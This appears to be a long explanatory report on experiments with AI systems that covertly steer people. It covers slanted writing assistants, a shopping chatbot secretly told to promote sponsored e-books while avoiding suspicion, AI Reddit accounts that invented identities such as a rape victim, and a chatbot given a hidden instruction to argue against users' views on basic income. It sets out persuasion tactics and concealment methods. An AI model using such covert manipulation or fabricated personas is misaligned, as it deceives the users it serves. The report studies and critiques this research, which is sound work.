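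Requarth describes a similar result from a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Researchers had repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how they played. Those people still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a different outcome in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, using ordinary models with no hidden instruction. British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from the writer's rating, notes or finished paragraph, and the writer could edit that version before choosing between the two. In the main study of 1,501 writers, they preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases, and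 in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Readers who did not know the source rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers to find out whether the earlier writers simply hadn't known how AI changes writing. Most of the new writers had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing which paragraph they preferred. One version of the notice said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, another said that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, and a third said all of this. Without a notice, writers edited the AI's text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. None of the notices reliably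 changed either rate.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation and that writers may be accepting exaggeration in exchange for clearer, more confident text. A further experiment supports this conclusion. When the researchers automatically selected AI drafts closer to the writer's own stance, the exaggeration fell by more than half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version dropped from 58.9% to 48.8%. The less extreme drafts also came across as less confident and less clear, which writers disliked. Still, a notice about what AI "tends to" do lets each writer think her own paragraph is the exception. The study also measured which text people chose, not whether their opinions changed.

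### From the pause to the tab key

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, examined what happens between a suggestion and the decision to accept it. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, then watched a replay of their session on a video call straight afterwards. The interviewer paused the replay at each suggestion and asked what they had been thinking and what they had planned to write. Participants still had to rely on memory and could have confabulated their explanations, but the replay showed them when each suggestion had appeared and what they had typed by then.

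The suggestions appeared when people paused, which is when they would normally have been working out what to say. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." He started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others found the suggestions a relief, because judging a finished sentence takes less effort than composing one.

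People then checked whether they agreed, though for some it was enough that a sentence did not contradict what they meant to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, harassment and mental health, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Polished prose made suggestions easier to accept, since several people took it as a sign of expertise. Two said that after a few sentences they trusted the assistant enough to start pressing tab before they had finished reading.

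After accepting a sentence, people made it their own by shortening it, swapping in words they would normally use, or adding an example from their own lives. One participant wasn't sure that social media was good overall, so he deleted "overall" from a sentence that said so and kept the rest. These edits resemble the improvements that led people in the memory experiments to claim other people's ideas. Even a rejected suggestion could influence what people wrote about. Two participants who disliked the assistant's cheerfulness wrote rebuttals of its points.

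Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The writer considers whether she agrees with a suggested sentence, rather than what she thinks about the question.

To see whether the pattern held more widely, they reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' earlier experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. In the sessions without an assistant, the writers' pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. By this estimate, people spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task reading and judging the assistant's sentences.

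The researchers then used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and keeping in touch with family, and measured how closely the two matched. The right-hand column leaves out the text people accepted from the assistant.

| Measure | Whole essay | Only what the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each 10-point rise in its share of the suggestions | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
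| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of mentioning a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

The left-hand column is unsurprising because accepted suggestions are part of the essay. The right-hand column matters more because it suggests an influence on sentences that people wrote themselves. If 20% of writers would otherwise have typed something about loneliness, odds 1.65 times as high would raise that to 29%.

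But some of the influence could have run from the writer to the assistant, because the assistant continued what people had already typed. A writer who brought up loneliness would have received more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger causal evidence because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. But that comparison covers whole essays. For the sentences people typed themselves, the main evidence that suggestions came first is what they recalled in the interviews.

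### Approving sentences from someone else's menu

The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control throughout. When asked whether the assistant had influenced him, one said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." Another saw in the replay that her essay had moved away from her original neutral position, but she did not mind because she could have taken any of it back.

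They did have that control, but only over single sentences. Suppose the woman writing to the council would agree with five points in favour of the tram and five against, but the assistant offers only the five against. She reads each one carefully, correctly judges it true, and keeps it. Her letter is still entirely one-sided, because she never had to ask which points were missing.

Rejecting some of the suggestions doesn't remove the slant. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested favored its side. If a writer rejected half of those and kept all the rest, 75% of the sentences she kept would still favor that side. She would also remember rejecting many suggestions, which would strengthen her impression that she was in charge.

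Requarth similarly distinguishes the skill of spotting a wrong suggestion from that of noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has shifted. A person can therefore reject everything an AI offers and still come away thinking about different questions. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. He can then compare the finished text with those notes instead of relying on a feeling of control.

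### Why writing might move the writer

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to settle why people's opinions changed along with their essays, but she named three possible mechanisms: cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict, or when they act against their beliefs. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, the original theory holds that this discomfort motivates people to remove the conflict. A writer who has argued against her own view could do that by changing her view. In self-perception, which requires no discomfort, the writer reads her essay and infers what she must think, as the Swedish participants may have done with their altered answers. In biased scanning, writing brings one side's points to mind, and she is still thinking of them when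 she gives her opinion in the survey.

The three make different predictions:

| | Dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should move most | People who disagreed with the assistant | People with weak opinions | People who had thought little about the other side |
| What should reduce the shift | Another way to relieve the discomfort | Proof that the assistant had tilted the essay | Listing points for the other side before the survey |

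The existing evidence weakly favors biased scanning. If people had inferred their opinions from their essays, learning that the assistant was biased should have made them discount what they had written, but the debriefing had no effect. Biased scanning would predict that result, because learning about the slant does not supply the missing arguments. However, people who thought the suggestions were balanced may not have believed that their essays were slanted, and so may have seen no reason to discount them.

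The dissonance explanation also has problems. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm* repeated a classic test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after hearing that it was their choice, others wrote one with little choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who argued against their own opinion moved towards what they had written. But those with a choice moved no further than those with little choice, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports, although the theory predicts that they would. Critics have suggested that the laboratory settings or changes since the original studies could explain this. If the result holds up, it also counts against self-perception, since an essay written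 to order is weak evidence of what its writer thinks.

The results for people who accepted no suggestions don't show whether writing the essay changes opinions either, because those people still wrote one. If the suggestions influenced which topics they chose, their essays could have been slanted too, giving them something to feel uncomfortable about or infer an opinion from. A direct test would show people the suggestions and then have half of them write about something else. If those people's opinions moved just as far, writing the essay would not be needed to change them.

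### Assistants with no hidden instruction

In both studies of opinion change, the comparison group wrote without any assistant, so a gap between the groups could include effects of writing with AI in general. The 2023 experiment partly addresses this, because its two assistants pushed opinions in opposite directions, which AI assistance alone could not do. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, address it more directly. They gave all 672 participants an assistant while evaluating two candidates for a financial analyst job, and varied only its descriptions of one candidate, Jennifer. When the suggestions used words such as "analytical" and "ambitious", participants judged her more competent and offered her a higher salary, though they were less willing to work with her. Someone could reasonably welcome this steering, which worked through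 a few adjectives rather than arguments.

Assistants without any deliberate slant can also change what people end up saying. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three AI models revise essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

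In the same paper, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who let it generate much of their text were far more likely to take no side, with nearly 70% more neutral essays. But participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and undecided people may have relied on it more. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people sound more extreme, but their writers had first told the model where they stood. The two results at least suggest that researchers should check whether an ordinary assistant is neutral before using it as a baseline.

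How much of the opinion change would survive outside the laboratory is less clear. Researchers measured it soon after the writing task, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues do not know whether it lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. In the Swedish surveys, roughly half of the shift had disappeared within a week. The opinion experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. A newer model might write more convincing suggestions, or refuse a hidden instruction to argue one side.

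Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to find out what was possible. A company that wanted to avoid complaints would presumably choose a milder one. That would probably influence each person less, but fewer people would notice it. The experiments so far don't show how quickly the influence declines as the slant weakens.

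## A shopping assistant that secretly promotes products

People are bad at reporting how their opinions have changed, but researchers can count what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Many chose with help from an AI assistant that was secretly promoting some of the books. The researchers also compared an assistant that pushed hard with one that tried to avoid notice, a comparison missing from the experiments on writing assistants.

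Companies are already building something similar, though more openly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that businesses pay for and ChatGPT users reach by clicking on an ad. The click at least gives users a reason to expect a sales pitch, which most participants in the e-book experiment didn't have.

### Five ways to promote a book

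Whenever a participant described what they wanted to read, the software found the closest matches in the catalogue and picked a fifth of them at random to count as "sponsored". No publisher had paid for anything. What happened next depended on the condition:

- **Search:** an ordinary results page listed the sponsored books first, without saying so.
- **Neutral chat:** an assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and each book kept its catalogue description.
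- **Persuasive chat:** the assistant wrote its own descriptions. It had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled chat:** the assistant pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label marked each one.
- **Subtle chat:** the assistant had the same aim as in the persuasive chat, plus instructions to avoid suspicion, partly by keeping all its descriptions about the same length.

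The persuasive chat was therefore already covert, and in the subtle chat the assistant also tried not to get caught. Each assistant ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February, so whether a participant got a label was not strictly random. But they recruited everyone in the same way, and the two-week gap probably made little difference.

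### Why the sponsorship was random

Because sponsorship is assigned at random, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect, whatever their tastes. Even if every reader who sees a certain thriller wants it, the thriller is sponsored for only about one in five of them, so its popularity can't push the overall rate above 20%. This would not work with real sponsors, because a publisher might pay to promote books that readers would have chosen anyway. With random sponsorship, researchers can measure steering without asking readers' opinions or knowing which book each reader would otherwise have picked.

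| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Smallest share of those choices due to the push |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | – |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | – |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 56% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 52% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 34% |

The neutral chat's rate was reliably above 20%, while the search rate was not. But the chat's rate was not reliably higher than the search rate, so moving from a search box to a chatbot made little difference by itself.

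The right-hand column gives the attributable share from the first section, with the neutral chat as the control group. For the persuasive chat, this is (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2, or about 56%, which is a minimum, as before. This comparison leaves out the effect of listing the sponsored book first. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, the listing and the pitch together account for at least 67% of the sponsored choices.

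Salvi and colleagues call the 61.2% a "persuasion rate", but it is the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and about 27 in every 100 would have done so in the neutral chat. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant persuaded at least 34 in every 100, almost half of the 73 who would otherwise have chosen something else.

The researchers conclude that the effect was much the same for all five models, but the rate in the persuasive chat ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Each figure comes from only about 80 people, and the gap was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results show that all five models could steer shoppers, but not that they did it equally well. The researchers had also told the models that participants had consented to deception, which was true in the study but would be false if a company said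 it about its customers. This assurance may have made the models more willing to go along.

### Noticing bias and locating it

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes then saw a list of every book the assistant had recommended and marked the ones it had seemed to favour. Each person's score was the share of the books they marked that were sponsored. Someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

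This score combines two abilities, noticing that something is slanted and locating the slant. Separating them changes the picture:

| Condition | Noticed any bias | Marked books that were sponsored, among those who noticed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
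| Subtle chat | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The combined scores are low mainly because few people noticed anything. Those who did notice the persuasive assistant's bias could usually say which books it favoured. A shopper who knows this can reconsider those books rather than distrust the whole list.

However, the researchers asked only the people who said they had noticed bias to locate it. Someone who said they hadn't might still have guessed correctly, if asked, which book the assistant was promoting. Asking everyone to guess would have shown whether the people who missed the bias lacked the evidence or had it and never thought about it.

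*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots that worked advertisements into their answers. Some of the 179 participants used a version without ads. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot "felt like it was just giving suggestions."

### No group without promotion

To judge how reliably reports of bias indicate actual bias, researchers need to know how often people report bias when there is none. Salvi and colleagues could not measure this because every condition contained some promotion, even if it was only a place at the top of the list.

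The search and neutral chat conditions give a rough substitute. About 11% of people in each reported bias. In the search condition, the books they marked were sponsored about as often as chance would predict, so most had probably noticed something else, such as a preference for bestsellers. If about 11% of people would report bias whatever the assistant did, then the persuasion caused roughly half of the reports in the persuasive chat. People in the subtle chat did not report bias reliably more often than people in the neutral chat, but those who reported it were much better at locating it.

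A proper baseline requires an assistant with no hidden aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) included one in a trial with 233 people. In one comparison, 2.6% of people who used the neutral assistant reported signs of influence, compared with 8.1% of those who used a manipulative one. The groups were so small that 2.6% was apparently one person, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The false-alarm rate also depends on how the question is worded, so it may not be 2.6% in the e-book experiment.

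Participants reported steering far more often in an earlier experiment with books. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain spend ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* for some and *Kafka on the Shore* for others, and reversing its instructions would have changed the choices of about 36% of participants. When asked, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and 96% of those correctly named the book it favoured.

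The participants had several advantages over the e-book shoppers in noticing the steering. The instructions told them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, they had only two books to compare, and they could earn £2 for correct answers about the steering. But this experiment had no neutral assistant either, so anyone who reported steering out of general suspicion was right. The people who noticed the steering were still more likely to choose the book the assistant favoured. Noticing may have weakened the effect, but the evidence for that is weak.

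### What hiding the intent cost

The subtle assistant attracted less suspicion than the persuasive one, with a combined detection score of 9.5% against 17.9%, but it also sold fewer sponsored books. Compared with the neutral chat, the subtle assistant steered at least 14 people in every 100, and the persuasive assistant steered at least 34. A seller who used the subtle assistant to stay hidden would therefore have lost more than half of the measured effect.

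The subtle assistant may have been less effective partly because one line in its instructions required it to describe sponsored books and other books at similar length. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than its descriptions of the others, compared with 67 words longer for the persuasive assistant. The experiment didn't test how well an assistant would do if it could choose its own way to avoid suspicion.

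Salvi and colleagues write that influence "substantially exceeded" detection in all three chats where the assistant pushed sponsored books. This is true of the raw rates, but those include people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. After subtracting those people, the subtle assistant steered at least 14 people in 100, and 15 in 100 reported bias. In the labelled chat, the assistant steered at least 29 in 100, and 40 in 100 reported bias. Only the persuasive chat clearly fits the claim. There, at least 12 people in 100 were steered without reporting any bias, even if everyone who noticed the bias was also steered. The true number is probably much higher, because some of those who noticed would have chosen the same book regardless.

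### Caveats for the competition

To find out how the assistants promoted sponsored books, the researchers sorted their tactics into eleven kinds and had three AI models look for them in 1,207 conversations. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed. In the persuasive chat, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book, but rarely made outright false claims in its favour.

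The praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice, perhaps because nearly all of them contained it. Three other tactics did:

| Tactic | How often the persuasive assistant used it | Link with choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Adding caveats | 55 points more often for rival books | 20.9 points |
| Giving a flat, minimal description | 42 points more often for rival books | 18.9 points |
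| Tying the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points more often for sponsored books | 11.8 points |

The right-hand column compares an assistant that used the tactic on one side only with an assistant that treated all the books alike. These are associations, not proven effects, because the assistants chose their own tactics, and a reader who was already starting to like the sponsored book might have prompted the assistant to use more of them.

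Each tactic looks like ordinary advice. An honest bookseller might say "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow," and it may be true. A short description could just mean that there is little to say, and most people ask an assistant for recommendations because they want it to consider their tastes. The slant lies in which books got the caveats. To see it, a shopper would have to compare all five descriptions and rule out the possibility that the rivals really did suit her less. A chatbot could use the same method on the woman with the tram question by mentioning delays whenever it discussed trams but not when it discussed buses.

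*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that software can identify generated ads very accurately, but that researchers have tested it on inserted advertising text and not on subtler framing.

A shopper may be steered less toward sponsored products by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested language models that recommended products under operator instructions favouring a sponsored option. When the user added a short request for a table, ten open-source models recommended the sponsored option 47 times less often on average. One guess is that a table makes it harder to neglect some products because it gives them all the same columns. The experiment did not measure what people bought.

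### The "Sponsored" label

The share of sponsored choices was 55.5% with the warning and label and 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is also compatible with a reduction of up to 15 points, so it doesn't show that labels are useless. But the push still worked on people who had been warned, since they chose sponsored products about twice as often as people in the neutral chat.

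Only 40% of people in the labelled chat said that they had noticed bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label but didn't connect it to the way the assistant argued. Some may also have known that the assistant was promoting books but answered no because they didn't consider open sponsorship a form of bias. The label identified the promoted book, but it didn't show that the caveats about the other four were part of the promotion. In a few conversations, the assistant presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

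### The book or a dollar

After the survey, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. About two-thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again.

| Condition | Kept the book before | Kept the book after | Keepers who switched to the dollar |
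|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Subtle chat | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

Before the explanation, people who had faced a push kept their books at least as often as the others, and no difference between conditions was reliable. Afterwards, the share of people keeping their books fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three chats with a push, as about one in six of those who had kept their book gave it up. The share also fell by 3 points in the neutral chat, where the assistant had not argued for anything, so some people may simply have disliked learning that they had been part of a promotion.

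Salvi and colleagues take the results as a sign of "genuine conviction", since people who had only gone along with the assistant should have been quick to take the money. This is a fair argument against superficial compliance, but it can't distinguish a choice that people would endorse on reflection from the lasting effect of steering, because people would keep the book in either case. If the assistant convinced a reader that one novel was perfect for her and the other four were slow, she will value that novel at more than a dollar. Learning that it was sponsored doesn't tell her whether the others really are slow.

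The dollar was also the wrong alternative for this purpose, because someone might prefer the promoted book to a dollar and still like one of its rivals better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes a related point about studies of AI shopping agents: the product a model selects does not show how much the person benefits. ProMarket, for instance, describes a shopping experiment in which people who took advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. A more direct test of endorsement would show readers even-handed descriptions of all five books after the explanation and let them swap. If these readers kept the promoted book as often as it was chosen by people who had those descriptions from the start, little of the steering's effect would remain.

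### From books to beliefs

The assistants presumably worked by changing participants' beliefs about the books, such as whether a novel was gripping or suited their taste. But most participants had probably never heard of many of the books and may have found several on each list about equally appealing, so a small push could settle the choice without changing their beliefs much. The choice was also final once they clicked, whereas someone who comes to oppose a tram line will hear from its supporters later and can change her mind back.

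We therefore can't use the rates of 61% and 41% to estimate how many people a chatbot could turn against trams. Opinions shifted much less in the experiments with slanted writing assistants, where people already had some view of the subject.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people felt that the choice was their own. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt in control of the shopping, but combined the answers with those to other questions into a single satisfaction score, which was slightly higher for the persuasive chat than for the search page. They did not ask participants why they had picked their book, so we don't know how many would have mentioned the assistant.

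## Hidden persuasion in ordinary use, on Reddit and in an eight-week chatbot trial

Unlike the e-book shoppers, who were never asked what had swayed them, users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView say publicly what changed their minds. They post an opinion they accept may be wrong, and others argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (2016), a study of the forum, describes how a poster whose view changes replies to the successful comment with a delta (∆) and an explanation of why and how it changed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without disclosing this to the people they were arguing with.

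### The Zurich accounts

The researchers, whose names the university has withheld, described the experiment in an abstract that they circulated, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others one of three kinds of reply:

- **Generic:** the language models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
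- **Community-aligned:** a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.

For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen draft for harmful content, and a semi-automated account then posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

The table gives the share of replies that earned a delta. The 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data.

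| Reply | Earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters, which caused much of the later outrage, made no detectable difference. The personalised and generic replies differed by one percentage point, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

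The gap between AI and human comments is much larger but harder to interpret. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. If deletions were equally common in all three groups and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate for personalised replies would fall to about 8%, still about three times the human rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, also about 8%, though that count presumably includes follow-up replies. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, so bots may have awarded some of the deltas.

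The comparison with humans was also not randomised. The experiment randomly assigned each post a type of AI reply, but it had no control group of posts that received no AI reply. These posters had asked for counterarguments, and some who gave an AI account a delta might otherwise have given one to somebody else. The experiment therefore can't show what share of the deltas was attributable to the AI replies.

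### Posters knew what had changed their minds

The posters' situation was almost the reverse of the tram case. A poster who awarded a delta knew that their view had changed and which comment's argument had changed it. They also knew that the commenter was trying to change their mind, since that is what the forum is for. They did not know that the commenter was a program run by researchers, or that it might have a profile of them.

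In this report's terms, the accounts hid their identity more than their aim. The results provide little evidence about persuasion that people experience as their own discovery, because a delta records only influence that someone noticed and was willing to acknowledge. *Change My View?* (2026), a later study that tried to predict deltas, warns that they almost certainly understate smaller shifts in belief. The experiment would count it as a failed attempt if a poster drifted towards an AI account's position over several days and came to see it as their own.

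Even so, a poster can credit the right comment without knowing who or what wrote it. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Testimony, unlike an argument about costs, is good evidence only if somebody lived through the events. A poster persuaded by the supposed survivor could explain exactly what had changed their mind and still be relying on an invented experience.

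Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They had a language model label each comment:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93% |
| Cites outside sources, such as laws or studies | 75% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 73% |
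| Appeals to personal experience | 65% |
| Refers to an identity of the poster or the people discussed | 46% |
| Claims an identity for the writer, such as a job or a past trauma | 43% |

Every claim in the last row was false, because language models have no jobs or childhoods. Some were as minor as "I work in tech". Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. About 44% of the comments used vivid cases as evidence of how common something is, and 40% based claims about likelihood on how well something fitted a stereotype or a story.

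They conclude that the accounts reversed the pattern typical of human commenters, who claim authority in fewer than half of their comments and, when they do, rely on experience more than outside sources. But the human figures come from earlier studies of the forum, not from the same threads, so differences in topic or labelling could explain some of the contrast. The analysis also doesn't connect the tactics with the deltas, so the invented life stories may have persuaded no one while the citations did, or the other way round.

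### Why silence on the forum proves little

The researchers write in their abstract that users "never raised concerns" during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. They present this as confirmation that AI text is hard to tell from human text.

The forum's rules weaken that inference. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not prevent people from discussing fake AI accounts under that post. Some users may have suspected that a commenter was a bot but kept quiet because they expected a penalty for saying so, and nobody surveyed the posters to find out.

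The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so those accounts could still read the forum but nobody else saw their posts. The Post doesn't say how Reddit identified them. Reddit may have relied on the behaviour of new accounts rather than anything in their writing, in which case it would have had evidence that no individual reader had.

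### How the experiment ended

By Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, the experiment was already over when the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The backlash therefore did not halt the experiment, although reports often say it did. But it led the researchers to decide against publishing their results, after Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

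The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

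The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. Salvi and colleagues gave their shopping assistants a similar assurance, which was true.

The researchers defended their decision not to seek consent by saying that it would have spoiled the experiment, because people behave differently when they expect persuasion. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The problem the researchers described is real, though, and it applies to most of the experiments covered so far, whose participants knew they were in a study and did an assigned task.

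### A chatbot with an opinion to slip in

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on what subject. Participants then used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks.

The researchers built a platform resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to the platform. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42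 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- **Control (1,106 people):** they kept using the ordinary chatbot.
- **Stealth (1,422 people):** their chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Overt (632 people):** they used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

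The hidden instruction let the chatbot mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and was to not raise the subject if no natural opening came up. A second model checked each reply, and if the chatbot had forced the subject into its closing paragraph, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

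The caution was meant to avoid detection. In May 2025, people noticed at once when the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to be subtler.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Very different politicians have supported similar ideas, few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money.

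### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, participants answered three questions about basic income, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. Positive figures in the table mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
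| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

If opinions follow a bell curve, the overt conversation would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% of it, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion would move them to above 51%. The stealth effect passes the usual test of statistical significance only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction, and its confidence interval just touches zero. Participants also answered one of the three questions in each of seven weekly surveys during the trial. The stealth group's answers did not differ reliably from those of the other groups, and there was no clear sign of an effect building up.

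The result can't be due to the models being unpersuasive. In a separate test with 1,000 people before launch, a single conversation arguing against the participant's view of basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Where the effect was lost

To be persuaded, people must both receive a message and accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to compare the costs of chatbots and ordinary political campaigning. A laboratory study guarantees that everyone in the persuasion group receives the message.

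Five weeks into the trial, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. These changes helped raise exposure to 60% by the end of the trial. The researchers estimate that reaching that level would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Across the eight weeks, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

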